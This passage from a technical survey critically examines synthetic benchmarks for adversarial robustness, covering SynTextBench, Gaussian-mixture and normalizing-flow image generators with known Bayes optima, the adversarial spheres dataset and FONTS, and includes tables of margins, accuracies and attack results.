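Dividing by a variance close to zero would magnify noise, so they keep only the leading directions, which together account for 99% of the total variance. Whitening also distorts the distance between the classes. To compensate, they scale that distance by a ratio taken from the original embeddings. The ratio is the distance between the two class centres divided by the average distance of an embedding from the centre of its class.

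SynTextBench then applies the robust Bayes classifier for round clouds and computes scaled margins as SynBench does, with half the difference between the whitened class centres, μ̃, in place of μ. If task p gives an accuracy aₚ and an average scaled margin bₚ, integrating over the accuracy thresholds from a chosen minimum a_T up to 1 gives

score = (1/20) Σ bₚ · max(aₚ − a_T, 0).

Unlike SynBench, SynTextBench doesn't divide by the score of an ideal classifier, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that the embeddings reached 20% of the best achievable score.

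The procedure is also flawed because it estimates a separate whitening transformation for each class and then whitens each test embedding with the one for its true class, which a classifier in actual use would not know. If the clouds are Gaussian, the resulting accuracy is about Φ(‖μ̃‖₂), so it depends on the rescaled distance between the centres and not directly on how well a linear probe would separate the original embeddings. In that case the scaled margin is again a function of the accuracy and adds no information beyond it.

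### Results for nine models

The models have between 110 and 738 million parameters. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in missing words, and T5 to turn one text into another. DiffCSE-B, DiffCSE-R and ST5 are versions of BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and T5-base with further contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of related sentences together. The model labelled GPT is DialogRPT, which is derived from GPT-2 and was trained on human feedback to rank replies in conversations.

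Ko and colleagues compared the scores with SentEval, a collection of seven classification tasks and seven similarity tasks, the latter measuring how well a model's similarity ratings correlate with people's. The table gives the average over both kinds of task, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows results from an attack on real text.

| Model | Score, 8,192 sentences | Score, 32,768 sentences | SentEval average | Words changed by the attack (%) |
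|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST5 | 0.223 | 0.230 | 90.2 | 13.2 |
| DiffCSE-R | 0.196 | 0.202 | 88.2 | 14.6 |
| DiffCSE-B | 0.156 | 0.169 | 86.8 | 13.9 |
| BERT-base | 0.152 | 0.170 | 83.5 | 13.8 |
| BERT-large | 0.148 | 0.173 | 83.7 | 13.8 |
| T5-base | 0.130 | 0.158 | 82.8 | 12.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.129 | 0.140 | 83.8 | 16.0 |
| T5-large | 0.122 | 0.156 | 82.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT | 0.085 | 0.092 | 78.0 | 12.0 |

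The correlation between the score and the SentEval average is between 0.93 and 0.96, depending on the number of synthetic sentences. The best of the older measures, validation loss, reaches 0.65 at most. This is stronger evidence than for the image version, because it doesn't depend on a single model. At 8,192 sentences, leaving out GPT lowers the correlation only from 0.96 to 0.95, and also leaving out ST5 and DiffCSE-R lowers it to 0.71.

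Most of the agreement comes from the similarity tasks, which is odd for a benchmark designed around sentence classification. The correlation, recalculated from the published results at 8,192 sentences, is 0.90 with the similarity tasks and 0.67 with the classification tasks. GPT's low position may also be partly due to the set-up, because Ko and colleagues took its embedding from the last token alone but averaged the outputs of the first and last layers for the other models.

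### Robustness on real text

Ko and colleagues measured robustness with PWWS, an attack that keeps changing words in a real sentence until the classifier makes a mistake. They reported the average percentage of words changed, so a higher figure means a more robust model. They used five of SentEval's classification tasks and left out the other two because the texts were too short, averaging about three and six words. The results range from 12% to 16%, or 2.4 to 3.2 words in a 20-word sentence, though a stronger attack might need to change fewer.

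SynTextBench's headline correlation of 0.76 is with robustness and accuracy combined. Ko and colleagues ranked the models by SentEval accuracy and by robustness, averaged the two ranks, and compared the result with the SynTextBench ranking, so accuracy makes up half of the target. Based on the published ranks, SynTextBench's correlation is 0.88 with accuracy but only 0.45 with robustness. SentEval accuracy predicts robustness better, at 0.67, and description length, which involves no margins, does about as well as SynTextBench, at 0.48.

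Two models account for nearly all of the disagreement between the SynTextBench ranking and the ranking under attack. RoBERTa-base is the hardest to attack but ranks seventh on SynTextBench, while ST5 ranks first on SynTextBench but sixth under attack. Contrastive training raised RoBERTa-base's SynTextBench score from 0.129 to 0.196 for DiffCSE-R, but the attacker then had to change fewer words (14.6% instead of 16.0%). Ko and colleagues highlight the change from T5-base to ST5, where the score, accuracy and robustness all rose.

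RoBERTa also appeared more robust than BERT in a separate experiment. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, by Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, reports that word-level attacks never succeeded against RoBERTa-base, whereas one of them succeeded 93.75% of the time against BERT-base. But BERT's accuracy was only 48% before the attack, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### Why an embedding margin is not a number of edits

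An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but the smallest change to a text is one character or word. No sentence lies between "the film was good" and "the film was bad", though infinitely many points lie between their embeddings. The margin measures how far an embedding is from the decision boundary, but we can't tell from it whether any sentence has an embedding at the point where the decision changes.

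A bound on the effect of a single substitution could connect the two. If no permitted one-word substitution ever moves an embedding by more than D, then k substitutions move it by at most kD, and the decision cannot change if the margin exceeds kD. Ko and colleagues do not estimate D, and checking every combination of edits is infeasible. A 20-word sentence with ten possible replacements per word has only 200 single-word edits but about 7 × 10²⁰ combinations.

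Changing a single word can be enough to change how a model classifies a text. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) found that a significant portion of the adversarial texts produced by existing methods differ from the original by one word, and proposed a separate measure of robustness to such changes. According to MIT LIDS's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, certain words have an outsized influence on these changes in classification. An average margin over random sentences could easily miss the effect of those words.

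Distance between embeddings is also a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had a language model rewrite real texts and asked people to rate how faithful the rewrites were. For most types of rewriting, the rank correlation between the ratings and how far the embedding moved was only about −0.2. Embeddings often shifted substantially even when the annotators thought the meaning was intact.

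### Leaving out syntax

Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences have no real syntax. To defend this choice, they removed 284 common words such as "the" and "of" from a set of product reviews and found that a standard sentiment classifier gave the same label as before in 86% of cases.

That supports the view that much sentiment is in individual words, but the experiment doesn't test negation or word order, where syntax matters most. The list of removed words does not include "not", "no" or "never", and the remaining words stayed in their original order. A classifier that adds up the sentiment of individual words would be close to optimal on SynTextBench, but it could easily classify "not good" as positive.

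### Newer models and newer tests

All nine models are old and small by the standards of 2026, when Frank and Afli's comparison includes embedding models with eight billion parameters. SynTextBench has a later version, *On Robustness-Accuracy Characterization of Language Models using Synthetic Datasets*, which adds the argument that synthetic tasks prevent overfitting to particular test sets. *Understanding and Improving Representational Robustness of Machine Learning Models* (Ko, 2024) presents the image and text versions as one framework. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to generate sentences with known classes and score embeddings on them.

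Recent tests mostly edit existing text instead. *Sentence Smith*, by Li, Michail and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled generator. It converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, applies a hand-written rule to the graph, and turns the result back into English, so the tester knows what has changed. *FLUKE* (2025) makes minimal edits, from spelling to dialect and style, and finds that their effect depends heavily on the task. *GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026) does combine generated text with a margin, but the margin measures how firmly a chatbot refuses harmful requests.

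HTEB is the broadest of the new embedding tests. It covers 16 models and 32 datasets, and rewrites the texts in eight ways, including paraphrase, summary and translation. On English datasets, the rewriting lowered scores by an average of 8.4 percentage points, or 4.6 without the translations. NV-Embed-v2, which came first on the original texts, dropped to fourth. In three model families, larger versions scored higher, but the gap between scores on original and rewritten texts mostly stayed around five points.

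HTEB starts from real text, so it has no known optimum, and rewriting can change the correct answer. People rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5 before and after paraphrasing, and 12% of the ratings differed by more than one point. Some of the measured drop may therefore come from changes in meaning rather than errors by the embedding model.

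## Realistic image generators with a computable optimum

SynBench has a known optimum, but its images look like random noise. Two other studies generated recognisable images from models whose optimal classifier can still be calculated exactly. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) generated faces and digits from Gaussian mixtures and compared the margins of trained classifiers with those of the optimal one. Theisen and colleagues used an invertible network and compared only error rates.

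### Faces from thin Gaussian clouds

A single Gaussian is a poor model of faces, and for large images it is also unmanageable. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, so its covariance matrix has more than a billion distinct entries. Richardson and Weiss instead describe each class with a mixture of factor analysers, in which every component generates an image as

x = μ + Az + η.

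Here μ is an average image, z is a short list of independent standard normal numbers (ten for faces, six for digits), A is a matrix that turns those numbers into changes to the image, and η is independent pixel noise with a small variance σ². The component's covariance is AAᵀ + σ²I. Since AAᵀ has low rank, the component's samples spread widely in at most ten directions and very little in all the others. Many such components, tilted at different angles, can cover a curved data manifold much as flat tiles can cover a dome.

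To make a dataset, they fitted one mixture to smiling faces, for example, and another to faces that weren't smiling, and drew new pictures from both. The Bayes-optimal classifier computes the density of a picture under each mixture and picks the class with the higher one. The low rank makes this cheap, because

(AAᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ = (I − A(AᵀA + σ²I)⁻¹Aᵀ) / σ²,

so the only matrix to invert has ten rows instead of tens of thousands.

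Richardson and Weiss made 12 face datasets from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses", and three digit datasets from MNIST. The generated pictures are somewhat blurred but fairly close to the originals. On five of the face tasks, networks trained on generated pictures classified an average of 87.1% of real photographs correctly, compared with 92.2% for networks trained on real photographs.

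### When the optimal classifier is robust

The optimal classifier is robust if all the clouds have the same widths, including the same small σ. As σ shrinks, comparing densities becomes equivalent to finding the cloud whose central plane (the points μ + Az) is nearest to the picture. Let d be the smallest distance between a plane of one class and a plane of the other. A picture starts almost on a plane of its own class and at least d from any plane of the other class. A perturbation changes each of these distances by at most the perturbation's length, so it must be at least d/2 long to change the decision. The proof also assumes that the clouds within a class are well separated.

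The number of pixels does not appear in this result, so high dimension alone doesn't make adversarial examples unavoidable. The prediction held in the dataset of male and female faces, where pictures were an average of 6.2 from the nearest plane of the other class, and attacks on the optimal classifier needed perturbations of about half that, 3.3.

The optimal classifier is fragile when one class varies far less than the other in some direction. Suppose a single measurement has a mean of zero in both classes, but a standard deviation of 0.01 in class A and 1 in class B. The best rule answers A for readings within 0.030 of zero and is right 98.7% of the time. Every reading it assigns to A is within 0.030 of the boundary, so an adversary who can shift readings by up to 0.1 can change all of those decisions.

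Not every classifier for this task is fragile. With the same budget of 0.1, the rule with the best ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of 44.8%. Widening the interval from 0.030 to 0.13 raises robust accuracy by 46 points, to 90.8%, but lowers ordinary accuracy to 94.8%. The two boundaries are only 0.1 apart, in line with the result of Morris and colleagues and with the examples in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024).

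Richardson and Weiss calculate only the ordinary optimum. This hardly matters for their symmetric datasets, because the ordinary optimum is almost perfectly robust to perturbations shorter than d/2. The ordinary optimum could be much less robust than is achievable on asymmetric datasets.

In the symmetric datasets, σ is 0.01 in every component. In the asymmetric ones, each class also has one broad component, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. Adding this component cut the average perturbation needed to fool the optimal classifier from 3.3 to 0.9 for male and female faces, from 3.1 to 0.8 for smiling, and from 3.0 to 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6. As with SynBench, the reference depends on a covariance that the tester chose.

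### Trained classifiers against the optimum

On the symmetric datasets, Richardson and Weiss trained a small convolutional network (CNN) and two kinds of support vector machine (SVM). An SVM is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin. The linear SVM can only have a flat boundary. The RBF SVM compares a picture with stored training examples, giving more weight to closer ones, so its boundary can curve. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations that changed each classifier's decision.

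| Dataset | Optimal classifier | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

For faces, a perturbation below 1.5 is almost invisible, while one of about 3 visibly changes the picture. The CNN's margins are about a quarter of the optimal classifier's on the three face tasks, and between 60% and 70% of the optimal classifier's on the digits.

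Accuracy on unperturbed images does not show any of this. In all 15 datasets, the CNN classified 98 to 100% of these images correctly, and the linear SVM classified 100% correctly. The linear SVM would get a perfect score on a benchmark that measured only accuracy, although its margins on these faces are less than a fifth of the optimal margins.

A network can be fragile because no classifier could be both accurate and robust on the data, or because training failed to find one that is. On the symmetric datasets such a classifier exists, so the fragility must come from the network or its training. The CNN and the optimal classifier agree on nearly every image drawn from the mixtures. They differ in the space between the thin clouds of data, where there are almost no training images and ordinary training does little to keep the decision boundary midway between the clouds.

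The CNN's margins did not improve significantly with up to a million training pictures, and wider and deeper networks did no better. The shortage of training examples that Schmidt and colleagues proposed as a cause of adversarial vulnerability can't easily explain this, at least on these datasets. Adversarial training produced a robust CNN in only one of the settings tried, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal classifier.

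The RBF SVM shows that a learner can get wide margins from the same training pictures, but Richardson and Weiss overstate its success. Its accuracy averaged 95% across the 12 face datasets and was only 86% for brown hair, where the CNN reached 99%. Its measured margins may also be too large, because a better attack might find smaller perturbations. On 22% of the eyeglasses pictures, the attack failed to change the decision even with no limit on the perturbation, though replacing the picture with one from the other class would have changed it.

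The same order appeared on real photographs, where the optimum is unknown. On five CelebA tasks and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, it took larger perturbations to fool the RBF SVM than the CNN or the linear SVM. The RBF SVM was also about 7% less accurate than the CNN on the CIFAR-10 pairs, so there may still be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness for real images.

### Normalizing flows and the unchanged Bayes error

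The mixtures' classes are almost perfectly separable, so the difficulty can't be varied. Theisen and colleagues can set the difficulty by using a normalizing flow, a network T that turns Gaussian noise z into an image x = T(z) and can run backwards to recover z from x. Many layers of their flow, Glow, leave half of their input values unchanged and scale and shift the other half by amounts calculated from the first half, so each step is easy to undo.

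Each class j has its own Gaussian, N(μⱼ, Σ), but all classes share the covariance Σ and the network T. If qⱼ is the density of the noise for class j, the density of the images is

pⱼ(x) = qⱼ(z) · |det J(x)|, where z = T⁻¹(x).

J is the matrix of derivatives of T⁻¹, and the absolute value of its determinant measures how much T⁻¹ expands or shrinks a small volume around x. Training adjusts T, the means and Σ to maximize the density of the real images.

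The volume factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare two classes:

p₁(x) / p₂(x) = q₁(z) / q₂(z).

The most probable class for an image is therefore the most probable class for its noise vector, so classifying images has the same Bayes error as classifying noise vectors. When the K classes share a covariance, the decision boundaries in noise space are flat, and computing the Bayes error requires only a (K − 1)-dimensional integral. Theisen and colleagues computed this integral numerically, but memory limited them to images of 32 by 32 pixels.

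To set the difficulty, they multiply Σ by τ², where τ is called the temperature. For two equally common classes,

Bayes error = 1 − Φ(D / 2τ), where D = √((μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)).

With D = 4, for example, the lowest possible error is 0.003% at τ = 0.5, 2.3% at τ = 1 and 15.9% at τ = 2. But moving τ away from 1 makes the images less realistic, because the flow fits the real images best at τ = 1.

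### How close the tested classifiers came

Theisen and colleagues trained a standard CNN on generated versions of MNIST and a Wide-ResNet, a strong convolutional design, on generated versions of Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 images in each training set. Both networks came close to the optimum on easy versions, below τ = 1 for MNIST and τ = 0.5 for Fashion-MNIST. The gap widened above τ = 1.5 for MNIST and τ = 1 for Fashion-MNIST.

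At τ = 1, the lowest possible error (the Bayes error) on the generated Fashion-MNIST images is 3.36%. Newer designs had lower errors than older ones, but even the Wide-ResNet stayed well above the Bayes error. A better design might not close the gap, because 60,000 examples may be too few for any method to reach the Bayes error.

As with CIFAR-10, published classifiers had already achieved lower error on the real images than the flow's supposed minimum for five of the other ten datasets. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to tell how close the flow's minimum is to the minimum for the real images. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* gives another reason for caution, citing earlier work which showed that naively trained flows classify natural images very poorly.

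### Why the margins change

Theisen and colleagues measured accuracy, not robustness. Their theorem doesn't extend to margins because an invertible map preserves the most probable class at each point but can change the distances between points.

Suppose the noise consists of two independent numbers with variance 1, and the class centres are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The best accuracy is 97.7%, and each centre is 2 from the boundary. Let T divide the first number by 1,000 and leave the second alone. This map is invertible, so the best accuracy is still 97.7%, but each centre is now 0.002 from the boundary. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 0.002 can make the two classes of images identical, so no classifier can do better than chance. The same budget in the noise space would reduce the best accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points.

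More generally, suppose that T stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and T⁻¹ by a factor of at most M. If the optimal classifier has a margin m at some point in the noise space, its margin at the corresponding image lies between

m/M and L·m.

In the example, L is 1 and M is 1,000, so the bounds for a class centre are 0.002 and 2. Such bounds are useful only if the flow nearly preserves distances.

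Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) point out in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that a curved map can make a boundary that is flat in the noise space highly curved in the image space, so the simple formula for the distance to a flat boundary no longer applies. The robust Bayes classifier also can't be computed, because the Gaussian result of Bhagoji and colleagues requires the region of permitted perturbations to have the same shape everywhere, and the image-space ball corresponds to a differently shaped region around each noise vector.

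Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, used the upper side of the relation to put a ceiling on robust accuracy, for generators without a computable optimum. For a classifier with an error rate of at least α in every class, the ceiling is

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L),

plus a small allowance for places where the generator stretches more than L. On generated pictures of ten ImageNet classes with an ℓ2 budget of 2, the ceiling was 81.8%, and the best adversarially trained network reached 49.1%. But there may be no classifier that attains the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues also estimated L by sampling nearby points, which gives too low a value, so the true ceiling is probably higher and even less informative.

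A more direct method would be to attack the flow's optimal classifier in image space, as Richardson and Weiss did with their mixtures. A flow provides exact log densities and their gradients, so standard attacks would work. They would give upper bounds on the classifier's margins, but the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy need not be the most robust.

### Larger flows and exact class probabilities

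Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, extended the approach to larger images with a newer flow, TarFlow. They modelled AFHQ, a set of animal faces in three classes, at 256 by 256 pixels, and all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64. They computed the probability of each class for an image by applying Bayes' rule to the image's density under every class, instead of integrating in the noise space.

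With these probabilities, a classifier's average loss splits into an unavoidable part, due to ambiguous images, and a part that better learning could remove. On AFHQ, as a ResNet-18's training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, the removable part fell from 0.160 to 0.026. For a vision transformer without pretraining, it fell only from 0.131 to 0.117.

Khorasani and colleagues estimate the Bayes error at 0.23% for AFHQ and 4.03% for ImageNet. Five architectures trained on 50,000 generated animal faces had error rates between 1.97% and 3.02%. But the AFHQ estimate is doubtful because they smoothed the class probabilities for that dataset with a temperature of 500. If this means they divided the log densities by 500, the most probable class stays the same but the probabilities become far less certain, and the true Bayes error could be well below 0.23%. The ImageNet estimate does not have this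 problem because they used a temperature of 1.

The TarFlow images are far more realistic than SynBench's, with an FID of 28 for AFHQ and 13 for ImageNet, compared with at least 361 for SynBench's noise. But they are smoother than photographs. On AFHQ, they have 56 to 69% of the pixel-level texture variance of real photographs. This could matter for robustness, since adversarial perturbations often consist of fine texture.

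Exact class probabilities can also be used to check other estimators of the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) distinguishes methods that start from labelled examples from those that start from soft labels, which give the probability of each class. With two classes, the Bayes error is the average probability of the less likely class. A flow provides these probabilities without human annotators, so a researcher could compare an estimator's result on generated images with the exact Bayes error.

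### Testing frozen pretrained networks

A benchmark for pretrained networks could combine the two approaches. The tester would draw labelled images from a mixture or a flow, train a linear probe on the frozen network's representations of them, and compare the probe's accuracy with the Bayes optimum. The tester would then run the same attack, under the same norm, on the probe (through the network) and on the optimal classifier, and compare the sizes of the perturbations needed to change their predictions.

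This would avoid SynBench's main weakness as a robustness test, because both margins would be measured in image space. It would take much more computation, since the tester must attack two models for every picture. If the network needs larger inputs than the generator produces, the tester should attack the small picture before enlarging it, so that the network and the optimum are tested against the same perturbations.

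Mixtures suit the margin comparison better, because Richardson and Weiss's theorem predicts the optimal margins. Flows suit the accuracy comparison better, because the tester can adjust their difficulty. As with SynBench, the tester would have to check how much the results depend on the number of training images.

None of these studies tests a frozen pretrained network in this way. In the closest experiment, Khorasani and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 5,000 generated animal faces. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the training images reduced accuracy on clean test images from 97.7% to 76.9%, with large differences between runs. The noise was random and affected only the training images, so the experiment doesn't measure resistance to attack.

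## Datasets whose manifold is known exactly

The Gaussian mixtures of Richardson and Weiss lie close to low-dimensional planes, but a little pixel noise spreads them in every direction. Two other groups left out the noise and built datasets in which every example lies exactly on a surface they chose. With such data, a tester can distinguish on-manifold attacks, which turn an example into another that the generator could have produced, from off-manifold attacks, which turn it into something the generator never produces.

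### Two concentric spheres

The simpler dataset comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each example is a point with 500 coordinates, drawn uniformly from one of two spheres centred on the origin, an inner one of radius 1 and an outer one of radius 1.3. The classifier has to predict which sphere the point came from.

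A perfect classifier only needs to compare the input's ℓ2 norm with 1.15. Every example is 0.15 from this decision boundary, so the best possible robust accuracy is 100% for ℓ2 perturbations smaller than 0.15. It drops to 50% at 0.15, because the adversary can then move points from both spheres to radius 1.15, where the two classes coincide.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million examples, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the input to its original length after every step, which keeps the point on its sphere and preserves its true class. On the inner sphere, this on-manifold attack found that the nearest error was on average 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no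 errors in the same kind of network.

The distance of 0.18 is small for such a rare error, but it is larger than the 0.15 between the sphere and the best possible boundary, so an attacker who could leave the sphere would not need these errors. They matter because they are ordinary mistakes on valid data, yet a random test set of 20 million examples contained none of them.

A simpler network in the same paper makes it clear how this can happen. Its hidden units square their inputs, so after a rotation of the axes its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

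Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1.

The classifier is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. They all did when it was trained on unlimited data. When it was trained on a million examples, most fell outside the range (325 according to the text, 394 according to a caption), yet the classifier again made no errors on 20 million random points.

A random point's squared length is spread fairly evenly over the 500 axes, so the point's classification depends mostly on the average coefficient. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.1. Every coefficient is outside the correct range, but the average is 0.75, well inside it. The normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use puts the error rate at about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ on the inner sphere and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ on the outer one, and the exact rates are even lower. But an attacker can cause an error every time by rotating an inner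 point until it lies entirely along axes with a coefficient of 1.1.

### Why a small error rate puts errors nearby

The main theorem of Gilmer and colleagues applies to any classifier, whatever its design. If it classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one half, then the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

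where n is the number of dimensions. The proof has three steps:

1. Of all error sets that cover a given share of the sphere, the one that is furthest away on average is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shapes expand most slowly.
2. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore starts only 2.33/√n above the equator.
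3. Almost all points lie close to the equator, so their average distance to the cap is also about 2.33/√n.

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Largest average distance, n = 500 | Largest average distance, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.033 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.213 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.268 | 0.085 |

Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and measured them while their error rates were still high enough to estimate. All came close to the limit, so increasing the distance much further would have required a lower error rate.

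The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and robust classifiers for the spheres exist. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs one and notes that a nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the outer sphere. It fails because a random outer point is typically farther from another outer point (1.84) than from an inner one (1.64).

The first two steps of the proof depend on the sphere's rotational symmetry, which makes it impossible to keep errors far from most points. Real data lack this symmetry. Gilmer and colleagues took the direction in which MNIST digits vary most and marked off the 1% of images furthest along it. If a classifier's errors were exactly those images, the average distance to the nearest error would be 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3, while the adversarially trained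 network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 1.4% and an average distance of roughly 5.0. MNIST networks can therefore become much more robust without becoming more accurate, unlike the networks on the spheres. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Transformed letters

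FONTS looks more like an ordinary image dataset. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) builds it from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Each letter in each typeface gets 112 random transformations, which makes 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers describe a transformation: two for position, two for shear, one for size and one for rotation. For a given letter and typeface, the manifold is therefore six-dimensional and lies in a 784-dimensional pixel space.

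The program that draws the letters is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how each of the six numbers affects the classifier's loss. If z stands for these numbers and dec(z) for the resulting image, the on-manifold attack looks for the change ζ that maximises

loss( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3.

The attack keeps the letter and typeface fixed, so the true class cannot change. It might produce an A that is tilted slightly further and that the classifier mislabels. The ordinary attack adds a pattern δ directly to the pixels, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.3. Both attacks have a limit of 0.3, but the limits apply to different quantities, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

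To test whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, Stutz and colleagues searched the images that the generator could produce with the same letter and typeface for the one closest to each adversarial example. This was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was nearly equal to the length of the perturbation δ. The attacks therefore left the manifold almost at right angles.

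A right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because random noise would also leave the manifold almost at right angles. A random direction in 784 dimensions has on average only 6/784, or 0.8%, of its squared length along a six-dimensional manifold. Stutz and colleagues give a better argument for why attacks leave at nearly right angles. A well-trained network's loss is nearly constant along the manifold, so the direction in which the loss rises fastest has to point away from it.

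Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and tested each one with both on-manifold and ordinary attacks. As the test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed, except on adversarially trained networks. For one simple network design, the ordinary attack's success rate stayed near 100% whatever the test error, and a rate that high could hide real differences in robustness. But on photographs of faces, they also measured the average size of the perturbations and reached the same conclusion.

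Adversarial training with on-manifold examples improved accuracy, especially when training images were few, but left robustness to ordinary adversarial examples unchanged. Training on ordinary adversarial examples required 1.5 to 2 times as many images as normal training to reach the same accuracy. A user who wants robustness to pixel attacks therefore gains little from a benchmark that tests only movement along the manifold.

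Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, because an on-manifold adversarial example is just a test error that the attacker has looked for. Results on the spheres suggest that this equivalence holds in practice only when the manifold has few dimensions. The surface of a sphere in seven-dimensional space has six dimensions, the same as the number of transformations in FONTS. If errors cover 1% of that surface, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error can be nearly 0.9, compared with 0.10 in 500 dimensions. When the manifold has hundreds of dimensions, a network can pass any random test of feasible size and still have on-manifold errors close to most points.

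### A line in a plane

A Gaussian with a full-rank covariance matrix has positive density everywhere, so it has no off-manifold direction to test. This applies to both versions of SynBench, since correlating neighbouring pixels changes the covariance matrix but not its rank. In high dimensions, most samples from an isotropic Gaussian lie near a sphere, but only one of the 150,528 dimensions at each point is perpendicular to that sphere, the one that changes the norm of the image vector.

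The difference matters even in two dimensions. Suppose that all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with class A at (−1, 0) and class B at (1, 0). A linear classifier answers B when

x₁ + c·x₂ > 0.

The second coordinate is always zero, so c affects neither the accuracy nor the training loss, and gradient descent leaves it at its starting value. A large c helps an attacker who can move points off the line. The last column of the table shows the results when normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the second coordinate spreads the data off the line.

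| c | Accuracy on the line (%) | Margin along the line | Margin in the plane | Accuracy with noise off the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 84.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 54.0 |

On the line, neither the accuracy nor the on-manifold margin reveals the weakness. Once noise makes the data full rank, the weakness causes ordinary errors, and training would reduce c. Accuracy on a Gaussian benchmark therefore combines how well a network separates the classes with how much it reacts to directions in which photographs never vary.

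Neural networks can behave like this linear classifier. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, trained small networks on seven points on a line in a plane. With standard settings, the decision boundary ran close to the points, on either side of the line. It was much further away when training started from smaller weights or included a penalty on large weights.

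They also proved that when the data lie on a flat subspace, training the first layer of a two-layer network never changes the part of that layer's weights perpendicular to the subspace. That part keeps its random starting values, and moving in a single direction off the subspace can change the decision for many different inputs. But the proof that such a perturbation exists requires at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d) dimensions off the subspace, for m hidden units and d input dimensions. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, it therefore covers only networks with at most eight hidden units. In experiments beyond the proof's setting, with data on a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, smaller starting weights made a three-layer network harder to attack off the manifold but had almost no effect on on-manifold attacks.

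Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that these leftover weights become negligible if training runs to convergence. In their own model, each cluster of data also has a small random shift in all directions of the surrounding space. The network learns these shifts during training, so its off-manifold weights don't vanish, even if they start smaller. The more dimensions the space has beyond those of the data, the smaller the perturbation an attacker needs. Haldar and colleagues infer that enlarging images without adding detail makes networks easier to attack. In three estimates, MNIST has between 13 and 38 intrinsic dimensions out of 784, and CIFAR-10 has between 9 and 32 out of 3,072.

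Both explanations could be partly right, since real training stops before convergence. The theorems behind them cover only two-layer networks, and neither shows that adversarial examples are unavoidable. In the line example, for instance, setting c = 0 gives the same accuracy as any other value and full robustness.

### When concentrated data allow robust classifiers

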